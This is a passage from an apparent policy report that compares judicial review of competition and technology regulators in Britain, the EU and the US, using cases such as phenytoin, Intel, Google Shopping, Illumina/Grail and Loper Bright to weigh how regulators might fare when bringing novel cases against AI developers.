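In its June judgment, the Court of Appeal left the question of whether to reinstate the fines for a separate ruling, and the CMA said it would make submissions. No such ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026, almost ten years after the first fines.

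The CMA twice found that the companies had broken the law, and the tribunal reached the same conclusion when it decided for itself. The years of litigation were mostly about whether the CMA had given good enough reasons. The CMA caused part of the delay because its first decision had gaps and its second investigation took more than two years. But a later panel misread the second decision, which added years more, and the CMA could not have ruled that out by preparing carefully.

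Other drug-pricing cases have gone better for the CMA. In one, it imposed fines of more than £100 million over a thyroid drug whose price had reached £247 a box, against a calculated Cost Plus of £4.63. The companies lost in the tribunal and then, in 2025, in the Court of Appeal. The phenytoin case is therefore a poor guide to the average merits appeal, although it indicates how badly one can go for the regulator.

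### How closely the tribunal must check a fine

On 28 July 2026, five weeks after the phenytoin judgment, the Court of Appeal ruled on the pricing of another drug, hydrocortisone. The CMA had found that the suppliers charged unfair prices, and the tribunal had agreed. The court upheld that finding. But it sent about £100 million of penalties back to the tribunal, according to Law360's *CMA Wins Drug Price Appeal But £100M Fines Face Review*.

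The tribunal had reviewed the fines by asking whether the CMA's method was "defensible" and free of material error. Brick Court Chambers' *Hydrocortisone Decision back in the Court of Appeal* (2026) explains that this was not enough because the companies had a right to an appeal on the merits. The tribunal therefore had to answer their objections and decide for itself what the fines should be. It could adopt the CMA's reasoning, but it had to explain why it agreed. A differently constituted panel will now consider the penalties.

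In the phenytoin case the tribunal had erred by criticising a decision that the CMA had not really made, and in the hydrocortisone case it had deferred too much to the agency. Together, the two judgments require the tribunal to read the decision fairly and then form its own view. In *Drug Rulings Clarify Pricing Test And Penalty Reviews*, the lawyers Morrison, Carroll and Kloub (2026) described the results as significant wins for the CMA on liability. The agency's position on fines is weaker. A regulator that wins on a new legal theory may still have to defend its penalty in detail, with no earlier fines for similar conduct to support the amount.

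The hydrocortisone ruling drew on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to online safety fines, which can be just as large but which companies can challenge only on judicial review grounds.

### Judicial review of mergers, markets and digital platforms

The Competition Appeal Tribunal also hears challenges to the CMA's decisions on mergers and on markets that are not working well. In these cases it applies the same principles as the High Court in judicial review. It works mostly from documents and rarely hears witnesses. A company that challenges the CMA's conclusion, rather than its procedure or its reading of the law, has to show that no reasonable authority could have reached that conclusion.

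Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of short animated images, shows how judicial review works in a novel case. In 2021, the CMA ordered Meta to sell the company, partly because Giphy might have grown into a competitor in advertising, although it had no advertising business in Britain at the time. Meta challenged the order on six grounds. In June 2022, the tribunal rejected five, including Meta's attack on the theory about future competition. The CMA lost on the sixth because it had not given Meta important information about another deal in the same market. It reconsidered the case and ordered the sale again that October.

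In a merits appeal, Meta's economists could have tried to persuade the tribunal that Giphy would never have become a serious rival. On judicial review, the tribunal only had to decide whether the CMA's prediction was reasonable. The dispute, including the second decision, ended less than a year after the original order.

The digital markets regime uses the same judicial review standard for designations and conduct rules. These decisions also depend heavily on predictions, such as whether a company will keep its market power as AI changes how people search. Companies get fuller protection against fines, which they can appeal on the merits. This division favours the CMA if the most novel part of a case is the rule itself, because the tribunal reviews the rule under the lighter standard.

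### Meta's challenge to Ofcom's penalty rules

Companies can also use judicial review to challenge a power before a regulator has used it against them. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. It also funds its online safety work through fees based on companies' revenue. In 2026, Meta asked the High Court to rule that Ofcom had calculated that revenue unlawfully.

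The dispute is about the most that Ofcom could charge, not any particular fine. Meta argued that Ofcom had defined the revenue too broadly, and that fees and penalties should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. It also objected to Ofcom's method for cases in which several services with the same owner are jointly liable. For example, a company with £100 billion of revenue worldwide, including £4 billion in Britain, would face a maximum fine of £10 billion based on worldwide revenue or £400 million based on British revenue.

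The High Court heard the case over a day and a half in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*, reported Ofcom's reply that the rules cap the fine but do not determine the amount it would impose. Meta's lawyer told the court that Meta and similar companies could end up paying most of Ofcom's costs. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law academic, thought Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain. The court had not ruled by the end of October, and no result had been reported by early December.

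On 30 October, Meta, TikTok and X lost a separate case against Ofcom. In February, Ofcom had asked them for detailed figures on how they moderate content, including how many users had seen harmful material. X said that answering would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the argument that the requests were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

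The October ruling attracted less attention than the dispute over fines, but it may be more useful to an agency building a novel case. A regulator investigating an AI developer needs the developer's own records, and a company that can resist requests for them may stop an investigation before the regulator makes a decision that could be appealed. The challenge still took time, with the High Court ruling about eight months after Ofcom sent its requests.

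### Attempts to change the standard

British governments have tried several times to make appeals against regulators narrower or more consistent. In 2013, ministers were worried about delay and expense. They counted more than 50 regulatory and competition appeals over five years and estimated that these cost all parties a combined £21.8 million a year, of which regulators paid only £3.4 million. One appeal over radio spectrum had lasted 14 months and contributed to the late arrival of fast mobile internet. A dispute about an investigation by the water regulator Ofwat had gone back and forth from 2004 to 2009.

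The government proposed a presumption that appeals should use the judicial review standard unless there was a good reason for a broader one. For Competition Act cases, it considered either judicial review or a fixed list of grounds focused on material errors. The Competition Appeal Tribunal publicly opposed the plan. The government did not carry it out for Competition Act decisions, which companies can still appeal on the merits.

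Parliament did change telecoms appeals through the Digital Economy Act 2017, which requires the tribunal to apply judicial review principles when a company challenges Ofcom's decisions under the Communications Act. The change was smaller than it first appeared, because EU law at the time still required the tribunal to take due account of the merits. It also did not apply to Ofcom's competition cases. When Ofcom fined Royal Mail £50 million under the Competition Act in 2018, the company could still appeal on the merits, and it lost that appeal.

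In its January 2026 consultation on mergers and markets, the government proposed that a committee of the CMA's board decide in-depth merger cases, which independent panel members currently decide. Judicial review would remain the standard for challenging those decisions. The law firm Paul, Weiss objected to this plan, which would not affect Competition Act appeals.

In July 2026, the government proposed that appeals against sector regulators should succeed only if the regulator's decision was "materially wrong". A company would have to show more than a reasonable difference of opinion or a small mistake that did not affect the result. It would not have to prove that the regulator had acted irrationally, as it might in judicial review. How far the test differed from a merits appeal would depend on how courts interpreted "materially", which the first companies to appeal under it would probably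 dispute.

This proposal also leaves the test for Competition Act appeals unchanged. The same consultation's plan to restrict access to the CMA's file could make an appeal harder to prepare, but the tribunal would still decide the appeal on its merits. Of these plans, only the 2013 one would have made it harder to overturn a fine on an AI developer for abusing a dominant position.

### The case for each standard

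Supporters of merits appeals point to how much power the administrative model gives a competition authority. British courts treat competition fines as close to criminal penalties, and a criminal court would do more than ask whether the prosecutor's view was reasonable. A full appeal gives the company one hearing on the facts before people who did not investigate it.

The first phenytoin appeal gives this argument some support. The tribunal found that the CMA had not looked properly at tablet prices or medical benefits, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A court limited to judicial review might have found the same gaps, since failing to consider relevant evidence can make a decision unlawful, but it would have been less likely to ask whether the CMA had examined the tablets in enough depth. However, the companies and the NHS waited years for the CMA to do the additional work, and it reached the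 same conclusion with a better explanation.

The argument for judicial review is strongest where a decision depends on prediction. Nobody can prove whether Giphy would have become an important advertising business, or whether a search company will still be dominant in five years. If a tribunal replaces the agency's forecast with its own, the new forecast may be no more accurate, and the parties will have paid for a long hearing. Judicial review is also quicker, which matters when the product in dispute may be obsolete before a merits appeal ends. A company also has less reason to challenge a sound decision if it cannot reopen all the facts.

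Judicial review gives a regulator less protection on questions of law, because judges decide for themselves what a statute means, whichever standard applies to the rest of the case. Meta's dispute with Ofcom is mainly about a question of this kind, namely what Parliament allowed Ofcom to count as revenue. Ofcom's expertise may help to justify the choices it makes within its powers, but the court decides how far those powers extend.

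For this reason, a move to judicial review would help some novel AI cases more than others. In the newspapers' complaint, the CMA has to persuade the tribunal on a legal question, whether competition law covers the use of articles as training data, and on a mostly factual one, whether the developer harmed the newspapers. Suppose it has a 60% chance on the law and a 67% chance on the facts, and the two are independent. Its overall chance is then 40%, as in the earlier invented example. If judicial review raised its chance on the facts to 90%, its overall chance would rise to 54%, just above the 53% it needs to break even when it has to pay the developer's costs after a defeat. Even if the tribunal accepted every factual finding, the CMA's overall chance would be only 60%.

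## How the EU courts review Commission decisions

In EU law, the standard of review depends mainly on whether a company is challenging the finding that it broke the law or the fine, whereas in British law it depends on the statute. EU judges can uphold or annul the finding, but they can set the fine themselves. A company brings both challenges in a single action before the General Court, and the losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

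Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs review of the finding. It allows four grounds of challenge:

- The Commission lacked the legal power to act.
- It broke an essential procedural requirement, such as the duty to give reasons.
- It infringed the treaties or a rule of law that applies them.
- It misused its powers by pursuing a purpose other than the one the law allows.

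Applicants usually challenge mistakes about facts and economics under the third ground, because a decision without adequate proof misapplies the law. If a ground succeeds, the court annuls the affected part of the decision. Unlike Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, the court cannot replace the decision with its own finding of a breach.

Article 261 allows EU legislation to give the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can raise or lower them. EU legislation does this for competition fines and for fines under the EU's newer technology laws, including the AI Act (Article 101). A court can change a fine even if it finds no legal error in the Commission's calculation. A company that asks for a lower fine therefore risks a higher one, although reductions are far more common.

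Suppose the Commission fined an AI developer €500 million for two breaches, and the General Court found enough evidence for only one. The court would annul the other finding under Article 263 and set a new fine for the remaining breach. It could not add a third breach, even if the hearing revealed one.

### What "manifest error" leaves to the Commission

The EU courts decide for themselves what the law means. They give the Commission more room on complex economic assessments, where they traditionally intervene only if it made a "manifest error". Since a merger case in the early 2000s, the courts have applied that test more strictly than the phrase suggests.

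Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal in 2001 because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The General Court annulled the decision in 2002, partly because the Commission had overestimated how quickly drinks makers would move to plastic.

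The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, arguing that the judges had replaced its forecast with their own. The court rejected the appeal in 2005. It said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the Commission's conclusions. The court added that the quality of the evidence is especially important when a prediction reaches far into the future and depends on a long chain of causes.

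In *Microsoft* (2007), the General Court extended the limited standard to complex technical assessments. The Commission had fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for withholding information that rival server software needed to work with Windows, and for tying its media player to the operating system. The parties disagreed about how closely rival servers had to interact with Windows to compete. The court asked whether the Commission's technical view had a sound basis in the evidence, rather than choosing a degree of compatibility itself. It upheld both findings and the whole fine. It struck down only the order that Microsoft pay for an independent monitor with its own investigative powers, because the Commission had no legal power to impose that.

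The Court of Justice tightened the standard again in 2011. In *Chalkor*, a case about a copper tube cartel, it held that judges cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to review the law and the facts in depth.

These rulings leave the Commission a choice between reasonable methods. If it used one economic model to estimate newspapers' losses from AI training and the developer's experts preferred another, the General Court would not have to decide which was better. It would annul the finding if the Commission had used the wrong sales figures or ignored evidence that readers had left for unrelated reasons. A well-funded company can challenge a decision on all these points, so the Commission's discretion protects its decisions less than the term "manifest error" suggests.

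### Intel: losing on the evidence

The Intel case has lasted more than 20 years and produced two fines. The Commission began investigating in 2004, after complaints from the rival chipmaker AMD. It found that Intel had abused its dominant position by giving computer makers and a retailer rebates for buying all or nearly all their chips from Intel, and by paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict products that used AMD's chips. The Commission called these payments "naked restrictions".

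| Date | Who decided | Result | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Commission | €1.06 billion fine | Rebates and naked restrictions |
| June 2014 | General Court | Fine upheld in full | Exclusivity rebates unlawful by their nature |
| September 2017 | Court of Justice | Case sent back | General Court had not examined Intel's economic arguments |
| January 2022 | General Court | Rebate findings and entire fine annulled | Not enough proof of harm to competition |
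| September 2023 | Commission | New fine of €376.4 million | Naked restrictions only |
| October 2024 | Court of Justice | Commission's appeal dismissed | No legal error in the 2022 judgment |
| December 2025 | General Court | New fine cut to €237.1 million | Unlimited jurisdiction |

Before the 2017 judgment, case law treated exclusivity rebates from a dominant company as unlawful almost automatically. In that judgment, the Court of Justice required the Commission to analyse the rebates' likely effects if the company produced evidence that they could not shut out competitors. The Commission had included such an analysis in its 2009 decision, although it considered this unnecessary, and the analysis now had to withstand full review by the courts.

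In its case against Intel, the Commission used the as-efficient competitor test, which asks whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant company could match its rebates without selling at a loss. In an invented example, a computer maker needs 100 chips, which cost either Intel or AMD €60 each to make. Intel charges €150 a chip, with €10 off every chip if the customer buys only from Intel. If the customer could realistically move only ten chips to AMD, it would lose the discount on the other 90, and AMD could charge at most €50 a chip to compensate, which is below cost. If the customer could move 20 chips, AMD could charge up to €100 and still make a profit. The Commission's whole case can therefore depend on its estimate of how many chips were open to competition.

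In 2022, the General Court found that the Commission had not adequately proved that share for Dell, one of Intel's main customers. The court called the Commission's analysis "vitiated by errors", according to Slaughter and May. It also found that the Commission had not properly considered how long the rebates lasted or how much of the market they covered. The court left the finding on naked restrictions in place but could not tell how much of the fine related to it, so it annulled the whole fine. The Commission had to repay the money and later paid interest.

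The second fine covered only the surviving conduct. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court held that the Commission did not need to prove the breach again or send Intel a new statement of objections. That made the second decision much easier than the CMA's second phenytoin investigation. The court found nothing unlawful in the new decision, but it reduced the fine by 37% to reflect the relatively small number of computers involved and a 12-month gap between some of the restrictions. Macfarlanes thought the ruling might end the dispute, though either side could appeal on points of law until February 2026.

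The remaining fine was 22% of the original. The Commission lost on the rebates because its evidence was too weak under a new legal rule that required more evidence than before. An agency that relies on settled law can face the same problem if the courts change that law during a long appeal.

### Google Shopping: a contested theory that survived

In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google displayed its shopping results in boxes with pictures at the top of the search page. Its algorithms could push rival comparison sites down the ordinary results, where even the best-placed rival appeared on page four on average.

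Many lawyers doubted that this was an abuse. Companies usually promote their own products, and competition law rarely requires them to help their rivals. Google relied on the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, about an Austrian newspaper that wanted access to a larger publisher's home-delivery network. Under that judgment, a refusal of access is abusive only if, among other things, the rival cannot do business without that access. Google argued that the Commission was in effect demanding access to the boxes and so had to meet the same strict test.

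The General Court rejected this argument in November 2021. Rival sites already appeared in Google's search results, and the complaint was that Google treated them worse than its own service. The court upheld the main finding and confirmed the fine using its unlimited jurisdiction. It annulled a secondary finding that the conduct had also harmed competition in general search, because the Commission had not provided enough evidence. This did not lower the fine, since the Commission had not counted sales in that market when calculating it.

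The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024 (The New Daily, 2024). The judges relied on the circumstances of the case, including Google's dominance in search, the importance of its traffic to comparison sites and the difficulty of replacing that traffic, so the ruling did not make every form of self-preference unlawful. The Commission won a precedent it could use in other cases if it collected similar evidence each time.

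The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* judgment of July 2026 helped the Commission further on two points where Google had hoped to raise the burden of proof. The Commission does not always have to show what the market would have looked like without the conduct. It also does not always have to prove that the conduct could exclude a competitor as efficient as the dominant company. PPC Land considered the second point more important for future cases than the fine.

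The General Court had already annulled one part of the Android decision in 2022. That part concerned Google's payments to phone makers and network operators that agreed not to pre-install a competing search service on a range of devices. The court found errors in the as-efficient competitor test that the Commission had applied to these payments, and held that the Commission should have given Google a hearing about the test. As in the Intel case, the weakest part of the decision was an economic test that the Commission might not have needed.

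### Illumina/Grail: a new reading of the Commission's powers

In September 2020, the American gene-sequencing company Illumina announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the turnover thresholds that trigger merger review by the EU or its member states.

The Commission worried about "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a promising rival before the rival has much revenue. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer deals to the Commission, was originally meant mainly for countries without their own merger control. The Commission began to read it as also covering deals that a country's own authority had no power to examine. Squire Patton Boggs' *Illumina/Grail* describes this use as controversial.

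After a complaint about the deal, the Commission invited member states to ask it to review the case. France did so, and five other European countries joined the request. The Commission accepted in April 2021. Illumina completed the purchase that August without waiting for approval. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023 for completing it early.

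The companies had separately challenged the Commission's jurisdiction and lost in the General Court in July 2022. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment on 3 September 2024. Its main reason in *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) was legal certainty: companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review, and by which authority. The judges found no general "corrective mechanism" in the regulation that would let the Commission review every important deal the thresholds missed.

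The Commission then withdrew its later decisions, including the prohibition and the fine. It had spent more than three years on a case it had no power to open. It still got much of what it wanted, because Illumina had given up Grail in June 2024 (Van Bael & Bellis, 2024). American regulators had also opposed the deal, so the Commission was not solely responsible for that outcome.

The quality of the Commission's economic evidence made no difference to this result. The Commission also could not rely on deference, because the dispute was about what Article 22 meant. The General Court had accepted the Commission's reading, which suggests that the Commission's position was at least arguable when it took the case.

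### The first judgments on the EU's newer technology laws

The Digital Markets Act imposes rules of conduct on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both laws use numerical thresholds in place of some of the economic analysis needed in a competition case. If a company meets the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can presume that it is a gatekeeper unless the company's arguments "manifestly" call this into question.

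Most challenges so far have concerned the decision to designate a company as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the Commission has won most of them. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that the Commission had overestimated the company's position in Europe. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024 (Agence Europe, *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA*), about eight months after ByteDance sued.

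Apple tried to split its App Store into five services according to the device, so that only the iPhone version would meet the thresholds. This failed in July 2026 because all five versions connect app developers with users, whatever the device, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). The General Court also refused to hear Apple's complaint about how the Commission had classified iMessage, since the classification placed no obligations on Apple. A company therefore cannot sue until there is a decision with legal consequences.

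The online fashion shop Zalando lost its appeal against its designation under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had counted more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, because the Act applied only to the part of its site where other sellers offered goods. It based that estimate on the value of those sellers' sales. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission could count everyone because Zalando could not identify which visitors had seen those sellers' products. A similar rule would help a regulator that depends on an AI developer's records, because the developer would bear the consequences of gaps in its own data.

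Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act itself, arguing that its special duties for large platforms violated fundamental rights. The General Court rejected the claim in November 2025. Here the court applied the phrase "manifest error" to the EU's legislators, who have broad discretion in policy choices. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) reports the court's view that the legislators could reasonably treat large marketplaces as a systemic risk. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, listed both Amazon and Zalando as having appealed.

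The Commission's two main defeats concerned procedure more than the purpose of either law. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, but the law required it to use a delegated act, a type of general EU rule with its own adoption procedure. The Commission appealed, although the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the judges kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

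The other defeat concerned Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods. The Commission designated it under the Digital Markets Act on 5 September 2023, using data from the previous three years. The Act covers such a service only if businesses use it to reach consumers. Five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited the number of listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. In June 2026, the General Court annulled the designation because the Commission had wrongly assumed that it could rely on the older data alone and had not analysed the effect of the change. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the Commission's reasoning on this point as partly "hypothetical and incomplete". Meta's messaging service, Messenger, remained subject to the Act.

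The ruling had little immediate effect. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, when too few businesses were using it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). But the court's approach could make AI cases harder for the Commission, because a developer might replace a model or change its safeguards a few weeks before a decision, and the Commission would have to explain whether the change mattered. The ruling concerns designation, which depends on what a service is like when the Commission decides, so it does not let a company escape liability for past conduct by making such a change.

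Companies generally have to comply while they litigate. The General Court postponed Amazon's duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the postponement. Peers reported that two pornography sites failed to obtain similar relief.

It is less clear from these judgments how the courts will treat fines under the new laws. The Commission imposed its first Digital Services Act fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over its blue verification ticks, its advertising records and researchers' access to its data. X, its affiliate xAI and Elon Musk each filed a challenge on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Apple has also challenged a €500 million fine under the Digital Markets Act, in a separate case that was still pending in summer 2026, according to REVERA's *EU General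 Court Rejects Apple’s Challenge to Gatekeeper Designation Under DMA*.

### Why decisions fail

In these cases, the courts more often found fault with the Commission's evidence, procedure or powers than with its theory of how conduct harms competition. They upheld the broad theories in *Microsoft*, *Google Shopping* and *Google Android*. In 2022, the General Court annulled the Commission's €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm because the Commission had kept inadequate records of interviews and had not considered all the relevant facts about the market.

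The pattern has limits. These are prominent cases, so they do not show how often each kind of error occurs across all Commission decisions. Judges who find a serious gap in the evidence may not need to decide whether the theory was sound. The categories also overlap. The 2017 *Intel* judgment changed the legal test, which then exposed the weakness of the evidence. In *Illumina/Grail*, the novel theory was the Commission's reading of its own powers, which the Court of Justice rejected outright.

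If the Commission loses on evidence or procedure, it can sometimes correct the fault, and it can still use the same legal theory in other cases. A defeat on jurisdiction can rule out a whole class of cases at once, so R, the harm from a bad precedent, is likely to be larger. Careful investigation does little to reduce the risk of losing on jurisdiction.

The *Illumina/Grail* judgment left the Commission one way to review small but important deals. A member state can still refer a merger that its own law lets it examine, and some countries let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. In 2024, Italy used such a power to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages computing for AI. The Commission reviewed the deal and approved it that December.

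## American courts: deference, juries and the choice of forum

American regulators have less power than the European Commission to fine companies without going to court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and often has to sue instead. Since 2021, the Supreme Court has also restricted what federal agencies can win, where they can bring cases and how much weight judges give to their reading of the law.

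### Chevron deference and its replacement

For 40 years, federal agencies benefited from a rule named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over air pollution. The Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let a factory count all its equipment as one source, so it could add a boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court accepted that reading.

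Under the two-step *Chevron* test, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen a different one.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats, although the statute did not clearly specify who should pay. The court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how judges review federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute means. They can still consider the agency's view, but only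 for its power to persuade. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* deference, after a 1944 case in which the court gave an agency's view more weight if it was thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

Suppose a federal law required a licence for any "system that controls critical infrastructure", and an agency applied it to an AI agent that schedules repairs for a power company. Under *Chevron*, a judge who slightly preferred a narrower reading would still have had to uphold the agency's reading, but now the judge would adopt the narrower one.

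*Loper Bright* matters less for many novel cases than this example suggests, because *Chevron* mainly protected interpretations that an agency had adopted in a formal rule or its own formal decision. Even before the 2024 ruling, judges decided the law independently if the FTC sued a company on a theory that first appeared in its complaint. The ruling does more harm to an agency that writes a rule for AI developers and then enforces it. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, also warned against overstating the ruling's significance.

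### How often agencies win

Barnett and Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71% of them. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reported how the results varied with the standard of review:

| Standard the court applied | Interpretations upheld |
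|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.3% |
| *Skidmore* deference | 56.0% |
| No deference | 38.5% |

The difference of almost 39 percentage points between the top and bottom rows probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges had some freedom to choose the standard. A judge who thought an agency was plainly wrong could decline to defer. The study also left out opinions that never cited *Chevron*.

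Deference may have influenced agencies before they reached court. Walker had earlier surveyed 128 officials who drafted federal rules. In Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?*, he reported that they thought a rule was more likely to survive under *Chevron* than under the other standards. They also said, to a somewhat lesser extent, that their agencies interpreted statutes more aggressively when expecting *Chevron* to apply. The survey is direct evidence that the standard of review affects agencies' choices, although it relies on officials' own accounts and concerns rules rather than lawsuits.

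Studies since *Loper Bright* have found a smaller change than the older figures might suggest. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) analysed decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of disputes over their statutory authority, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. A "win" means the court accepted the agency's interpretation, so the agency could still lose the case on another ground. The two percentages also come from different periods and sets of cases. Supporters of the ruling accept that the rate has dropped but see this as a success. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the drop as a sign that judges are again deciding what the law means.

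A Justice Department lawyer described even less change, saying in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in saying so.

Agencies may also have kept their win rate up by adopting only their safest interpretations since *Loper Bright*. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify about 500,000 published federal appeals and Supreme Court decisions, and built a theoretical model of what win rates can reveal about deference. He recommends that researchers pay more attention to practical constraints on judges, such as how many clerks they have, and less to the wording of legal tests. An overworked judge may accept an agency's technical explanation whatever the official standard.

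In the earlier invented example, a fall in the chance of winning from 70% to 57% would reduce the value of the case from £5.3 million to £3.4 million if each side paid its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. The agency would still bring the case. A drop of that size would stop only cases already close to breaking even.

### Where judges still defer

Congress can still give an agency discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, if the best reading of a statute is that it delegates discretion, judges decide only how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally. The delegation has to be fairly specific. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, the tax lawyer Judkins explained that a general power to make rules is not enough, but a power that includes some discretion can lead to deference.

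If Congress told an agency to require "appropriate" security measures for tests of AI agents, a court would decide for itself whether an online experiment counted as a test. If the experiment did count, the agency could probably choose whether to require an offline computer or constant human monitoring. But older statutes rarely contain instructions written with AI in mind, so the argument for deferring to an agency's choice will help regulators most if Congress passes new ones.

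Judges also defer to many factual findings. When an agency has gathered evidence and made a decision, an appeals court usually asks whether the evidence reasonably supports that decision. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental effects of a railway, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on such factual and technical choices. An agency that finds a developer's safeguards inadequate could therefore be in a strong position on appeal, provided it is allowed to decide the facts, which the Supreme Court has made harder in cases about penalties.

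### Limits on money and in-house cases

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) of the FTC's governing statute did not authorise refunds. The section lets the FTC ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop unlawful conduct, but the agency had also used it for decades to win refunds. In this case, the FTC had used it to sue a payday lending business for deceiving borrowers, and a trial court had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion.

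The FTC can still seek refunds in other ways. If a company breaks a specific consumer rule, the FTC can go straight to court. Otherwise it must win an in-house case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That second condition is especially hard to meet in a novel case. A developer that trained a model on private messages could argue that nobody knew this was unlawful, let alone dishonest. The FTC might get an order against future use of the messages but no money for the people who wrote them.

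In-house cases became easier to delay after *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023). Axon, which makes police body cameras, had bought a competitor, and the FTC challenged the purchase before its own administrative judge. Axon sued in federal court, arguing that the proceeding was unconstitutional, partly because the law made it too hard for the president to remove the officials in charge. The lower courts said Axon had to wait until the FTC's case ended. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because a later ruling could not undo the harm of being put through an unconstitutional proceeding. The justices did not decide whether Axon's objections were correct, and the FTC dropped its case later that year.

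Under *Axon*, a company can start a second lawsuit challenging the agency's structure while the first case is under way. It still has to wait if it is only arguing that the agency misread the law or the evidence. The ruling therefore mostly adds cost and delay, which a wealthy AI developer can bear more easily than the agency can.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) went further. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors and fined him through its in-house process. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trial in the kinds of case that common-law courts traditionally heard. The Court reasoned that the civil penalty was meant to punish and that the SEC's charges closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud.

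The court left an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined category that includes immigration, patents and tax collection. It had also applied the exception to some statutory duties with no common-law equivalent. An agency that accused an AI developer of lying about its safety tests would probably need a jury before it could impose a penalty. It would have a better argument for deciding the case itself if the developer had broken a new duty to report failed tests. But the court in *Jarkesy* told judges to treat the exception with care, so relying on it would add a second legal risk to that of a novel theory.

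### The phone carriers' fines

Justice Sotomayor warned in her *Jarkesy* dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. The Supreme Court considered one of those statutes in June 2026, in a dispute about phone carriers that had sold their customers' location data.

News reports in 2018 revealed that outsiders had misused phone customers' location data. A Missouri sheriff, for example, had obtained people's locations by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million. The carriers paid and appealed, arguing that they had been entitled to a jury trial. AT&T won in one appeals court, but the other three carriers lost in other appeals courts.

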